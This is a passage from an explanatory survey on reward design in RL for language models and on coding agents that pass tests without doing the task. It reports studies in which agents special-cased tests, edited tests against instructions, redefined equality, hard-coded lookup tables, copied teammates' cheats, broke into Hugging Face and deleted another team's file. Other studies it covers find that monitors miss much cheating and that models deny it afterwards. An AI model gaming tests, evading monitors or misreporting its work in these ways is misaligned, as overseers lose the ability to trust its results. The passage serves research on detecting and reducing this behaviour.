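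The minimum rule gives nothing for a brief wrong answer, so the proof about the easy action doesn't apply to it, yet it failed as badly as the sum. It even produced fewer answers that were both brief and correct than the gate did, although those are the answers it rewards. This is probably because the minimum gives no credit for a long correct solution, which a model could learn to shorten. The untrained model was brief and correct only 0.3% of the time, and guessing was the easiest way to improve on that. With the negative-answer reward, the minimum could reward answers to only the 5% of problems with negative solutions. The smaller model stalled at 0.387, and the larger one fell to 0.051.

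A minimum can work if the limit is looser. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses the simplest length penalty, which is to cut answers off at a limit. An answer cut off before its result normally earns no reward, so only correct answers within the limit score. The paper reports outputs more than 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods, and attributes losses of accuracy under length penalties to poor optimization. Poor optimization can't fully explain the Qwen results, because the gate worked with the same optimizer.

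With the gate, Qwen3-4B's answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and its pass@4 was 5 points lower. Qwen3-1.7B's answers were 33% shorter, and its pass@4 was 3 points lower. With the negative-answer reward, the gate did about as well as correctness alone on both models. The choice of λ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 gave single-attempt accuracy between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the sum.

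The gate doesn't stop wrong answers from becoming brief too. About 37% of Qwen3-4B's answers were brief and wrong after training with the gate, compared with about 8% after training on correctness alone, even though such answers earned no reward. The model apparently learned to write briefly in general, including on problems that needed more work.

On other models the contrast was sometimes smaller. With Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 128 tokens, the model trained on the sum learned to reason within the limit instead of giving bare guesses. It solved between 55% and 62% of problems in one attempt, compared with 62.7% for the gate and 76.6% for correctness alone. These problems were easier for the model, which had solved 55% of them before training. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the negative-answer reward, the sum matched correctness alone for most of the training run. Accuracy then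 collapsed from about 70% to 4%, which a short trial run would have missed.

A collapse can also be hard to detect from accuracy. On a set of problems too hard for Llama-3.2-3B, a model trained only for correctness reached 20.1% accuracy, while a collapsed model that answered in eight tokens reached 17.2%.

### Choosing which reward to trust

A gate requires one reward, the anchor, to be satisfied before the others count. To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved from the original, using the KL divergence per token on text that the trained copy writes. They choose the reward that moved its copy least, because they expect a reward that is easy to game to pull the model toward strange behavior.

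For Qwen3-4B, training on brevity gave a divergence of 4.18 and training on correctness gave 1.01, so the method chose correctness, as it did in every setting tested. Measuring divergence on the original model's text would have given 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, and the method would have wrongly chosen brevity. The original model almost never writes a bare guess, so measuring on its text can't show how much more likely guesses have become.

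The method can fail, though. Suppose a third reward is for answering in English, and the model already does so every time. All the answers in each group get the same reward, so the model doesn't move at all, and the method picks English as the anchor. The gate is then always open, and correctness and brevity are simply added again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't prove that a reward matches what the designer wants. In most projects the designer already knows that correctness comes first and can skip this method.

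### Gates outside the experiment

The theory covers two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and the method assumes a single primary goal. The experiments used synthetic side rewards so that the researchers would know how much these conflicted with correctness.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a similar failure with rewards a developer chose for practical reasons. Verma trained a small model to answer questions by searching, with a five-part reward: overlap with the right answer, support from the passages found, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent a later collapse. These logs come from one practitioner, so they show that the failure can happen without a planted trick, but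 not how often it does.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the other four parts by a factor that rises with the answer's correctness. If F is the overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1, the factor is F/(1 + e^−F), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. One drawback is that a completely wrong answer no longer loses points for wasteful searching.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) also handles graded quality. It describes a recommender that runs on phones and predicts what a shopper will search for next. Its designers multiply a quality score by a factor that shrinks as the reasoning runs further over a length budget, rather than adding a bonus for brevity, which could make up for a large loss of quality. An answer of quality 0.4 can never score above 0.4, however short it is. Reasoning shorter than the budget earns nothing extra,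 so the score doesn't push the model to keep cutting.

Giving credit for brevity only to correct answers is older than trust-anchored gating. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version in which a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 minus a small amount per token. The paper warns that even this reward often lowers accuracy. One reason may be that hard problems need longer solutions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Arora and Zanette that accounts for this by comparing each answer's length with the average length of correct answers to the same question.

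### Normalizing each reward separately

Other methods treat the rewards equally but change when GRPO normalizes them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them, to keep rewards that vary a lot from dominating the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their unnormalized sum correlates at 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Normalizing them first makes both correlations 0.71.

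Their main example was translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO raised its readability score by writing in English. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% of MO-GRPO's. But when the researchers added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, most of the gap in the judge's preferences disappeared. It preferred GRPO's translations 71.5% of the time and MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

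*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that GRPO can reinforce a partial success as strongly as a complete one. When GRPO compares two answers and one earns nothing, the normalized advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or two. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the better answer's total is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for correctness and length scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

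Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO didn't prevent the collapse. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.217 and again wrote nine-token answers. A worked example suggests why. Suppose a group has six long correct answers, one long wrong answer and one brief wrong guess. Because only one answer is brief, the brevity reward varies little across the group, and dividing by this small spread magnifies it. The guess gets an advantage of 0.91, while each correct answer gets 0.20. With a plain sum of the two rewards, the guess and the correct answers would each have had an advantage of 0.38.

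MO-GRPO corrects differences in scale, but here both rewards already had the same scale. The problem was that one mattered more. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style. Umer and colleagues also normalize each dimension separately. They prove that their method rejects an answer that exploits one dimension, but only if its weighted losses on the others exceed its gain on that one. The brief guess doesn't meet this condition.

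The disagreement with GDPO is less direct, because Li and colleagues didn't test it. The length limits also differed. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens, which leaves room to solve a problem. Accuracy dropped as their models first maximized the length reward, but the models could still reason, and accuracy then recovered. In the two-action model, a looser limit means a larger η. With ρ at 0.5, raising η from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the easy action's lead from 0.45 to 0.05. Li and colleagues' calculations for MO-GRPO show a similar pattern. With ρ at 0.9 and groups of eight, training always eliminates the careful action if η is below 0.18, but above that the outcome depends on the starting mix of actions. Separate normalization may therefore be adequate when a model can often earn both rewards at once.

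GDPO applies its weights after normalizing, so a small weight should keep its effect even in a group with no correct answers. But Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, which, apart from scale, is the same gate as Li and colleagues' with λ = 1. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also affected length more predictably with the gate.

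## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race around a course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress toward the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to maximize the score by circling in a lagoon and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

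OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards given along the way can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", meaning that an agent gains points for reaching a better position and loses the same number for going back, so a full circle earns nothing.

Developers often judge coding agents by a similar count, the number of automated tests a program passes. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the output with the expected one. Judging by this count is the limiting case of a weighted sum, with nearly all the weight on one criterion. Making correctness a gate worked for Li and colleagues because software could check whether a math answer was right. Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

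### What cheating looks like

Suppose an agent must write a function that checks whether a number is prime, but one of the tests wrongly expects "not prime" for 7. An honest agent lets that test fail and reports the problem, while a dishonest one adds a line that returns "not prime" whenever the input is 7, which is called special-casing.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes three other ways agents passed tests without doing the task. Some edited the tests, though their instructions forbade it. Some redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Others wrote functions that counted how often they had run and returned different outputs for the same input. The last two methods technically obey an instruction not to edit the tests.

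Some cases are less clear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing a date library and built its logic around the settings in a visible test. Such code may work well elsewhere or fail as soon as the settings change.

Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, which let them identify cheating without judging the code. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated. When they changed a single expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repairs to real software but only 2.9% of short programming problems.

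They also tried several ways to reduce cheating, using tests that contradicted each other:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3, repairs | 49% | 12% |

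The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. The low rate doesn't mean the agents had become honest, since an agent that can't see the tests doesn't know which wrong answer would pass.

All these rates describe what agents do when they can't pass honestly. We should expect less cheating on ordinary work, where honest effort often succeeds.

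### Hidden tests

Another method is to hide some tests from the agent and run them after it has finished. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 large tasks, such as building a database or an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature alone, and the hidden ones checked features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely.

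One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. The agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program scored highest on the visible tests, which was the lookup table.

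Adding the hidden tests to the score with equal weight would not have changed this choice, because the lookup table would average 48.5% and the real compiler 48%. Multiplying the two pass rates instead would favor the compiler, with a score of 0.23 against 0 for the table. But hidden tests used to choose the program become part of the proxy, so developers would need new tests to check the result.

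Zhao and colleagues call the difference between pass rates on visible and hidden tests the "reward hacking gap". The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. An honest programmer with an undiscovered bug would also have a gap, so this growth doesn't show that agents cheat more on larger programs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same point, and counts a program as cheating only if a monitor finds signs such as values copied from the tests.

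Zhao and colleagues' own inspection supports this caution, since they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones.

The difference in method may explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. A stronger model can have a smaller gap simply because it writes better programs.

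*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids both problems by planting loopholes in ordinary tasks and automatically detecting when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

### Monitors and confessions

Developers can also have a language model read the record of an agent's work to look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs.

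Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters within set rules. Every model tried to break the rules in some runs. When asked afterwards, models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

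Undetected cheating can inflate a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that 22 models had an average pass rate of 41.5% on similar tasks, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating.

User reports can't show how often reward hacking happens in everyday work, because nobody knows how many runs had no problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents, of which 217 involve reward hacking and 45 involve tampering with tests.

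### The Gray Swan tracker

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 recent models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the comparison has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Its definition of cheating includes more than gaming tests. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

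The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors").

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
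| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A capable agent doesn't have to cheat often on tasks like these. Differences between companies can't explain the whole spread, because Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its own tests, and concluded that training methods have a large influence.

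But we can't tell from the tracker which part of training matters, because these models differ in size, data, rewards and much else. A low rate might come from better training tasks, or from training on scenarios similar to Gray Swan's, even though the company keeps its scenarios private. A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it's being tested.

Comparing a model before and after a single change in training gives better evidence of a cause. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite *Countdown-Code*, which found that a set of examples with just 1% cheating can prepare a model to cheat heavily in later training.

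### Agents that copy a cheat

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions beforehand. The experiments used six frontier models, but four fifths of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna.

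The agents worked on impossible problems from ImpossibleBench. Their instructions prohibited special-casing and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, they could read a record of their teammates' code. Software usually marked this code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
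| Working alone | 7% |
| Empty record, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |

The second row shows that some agents began to cheat without seeing an example once they knew what the system would accept. An accepted cheat makes it even clearer that nobody is enforcing the written rule. This may be why agents copied the cheat less after reading a single line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Similarly, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat worked if the cheat had no label, but largely failed once the system had accepted it.

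The evidence is mixed on whether rejecting a cheat keeps other agents from copying it. When Vaid planted a cheat in the record and labeled it rejected, most agents copied it anyway. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat, about the same as with an empty record in the earlier experiment. The reviewer's decision may therefore have canceled most of the effect of the bad example, but this is uncertain because the reviewer experiment had no group with an empty record.

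Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Rare cheating can become a serious problem in a large team. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69%. With 256 agents and a rate of 0.8%, it is 87%. If the system accepts a cheat and adds it to a shared record, many of the other agents may copy it.

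Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, so copying isn't inevitable. But it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so a model that doesn't cheat on one set of tasks may still cheat on another.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Vaid's experiments never changed the models' parameters. A more lasting danger is that a model rewarded for cheating on tests during training will also misbehave elsewhere. An earlier Anthropic study looked for this by training models in a series of environments where the cheating became steadily more serious. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

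In *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's November experiments at AISI, using four open models. As Anthropic had done, they told some models about loopholes in the coding tasks through the prompt and trained others on made-up documents describing the loopholes. They then rewarded the models mainly for passing the tests.

In Anthropic's experiments, giving models permission to cheat during training made them misbehave less elsewhere, even though they still learned to cheat. One possible explanation is that training a model to cheat against instructions also reinforces disobedience, whereas with permission the same code is what the user asked for.

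Golechha and colleagues' models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but their wider misconduct was inconsistent. After training on the documents, their 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. On each of the other five, the rate was 5.5% or less. In a second run with the same setup, the model framed the colleague 39% of the time.

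They also trained comparison models the same way but with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo model because its comparison model had also become slightly worse. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misconduct before the models had any coding reward to exploit, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

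The effect of permission was also less clear. On the two tests where misconduct was most common, models with permission to cheat had the highest rates, the opposite of what Anthropic's results would predict. Golechha and colleagues tried this on only one small model, and most of the rates were low, so their result doesn't refute Anthropic's finding. But it suggests that permission may not protect every model.

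Golechha and colleagues suspect that because there were only three loopholes, the models memorized each trick instead of learning a general tendency to exploit flaws.

### Would better tests end the cheating?

After developers close the loopholes a model has been exploiting, a model that has only memorized those tricks will stop using them, but one that has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards may look for new loopholes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by giving a model contrasting beliefs about what earns a reward.

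There is good evidence that flawed training tasks cause much of the cheating. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models consistently learned to exploit weaknesses in four scenarios without being told to cheat. In a September 2026 review of incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic found that one contributing fault, biased reasoning, had become less common in newer models. It hypothesizes that updated training environments caused the improvement, but warns that reducing reward hacking in training is getting harder.

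Better tests don't always help. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others. Blocking one kind of cheating can also lead agents to another. When Kouremetis gave models stricter instructions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test system.

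Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy is safe against every possible policy, and the theorem on omitted attributes explains why the things tests leave out tend to suffer. We can't predict from either result how often a real agent will cheat. Better training and better tests can probably make cheating rare, as the top entries in Gray Swan's table suggest, but no fixed set of tests can rule it out.

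Acemoglu proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to narrow fields. The proposals depend on each other, because a simple metric for a broad task will leave out much of what people want.

Hard tasks will probably remain the most vulnerable, because an honest attempt at one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose passing earns 1 point, a detected cheat loses 1, and an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing. If every cheat passes the tests and a monitor catches 65% of them, cheating averages 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 points, while an honest attempt averages 0.10. If the monitor catches only 42%, cheating averages 0.16 and is the better choice. Both detection rates come from Zhong and colleagues' results on repairs. Using the monitor in training also makes it part of the proxy, since an agent can then gain by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

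A developer could also reward an agent for reporting that it can't complete a task. A reward of 0.2 would make such a report worth more than cheating in either case. The report would also be worth more than an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success, so the agent would give up on some tasks it could have solved.
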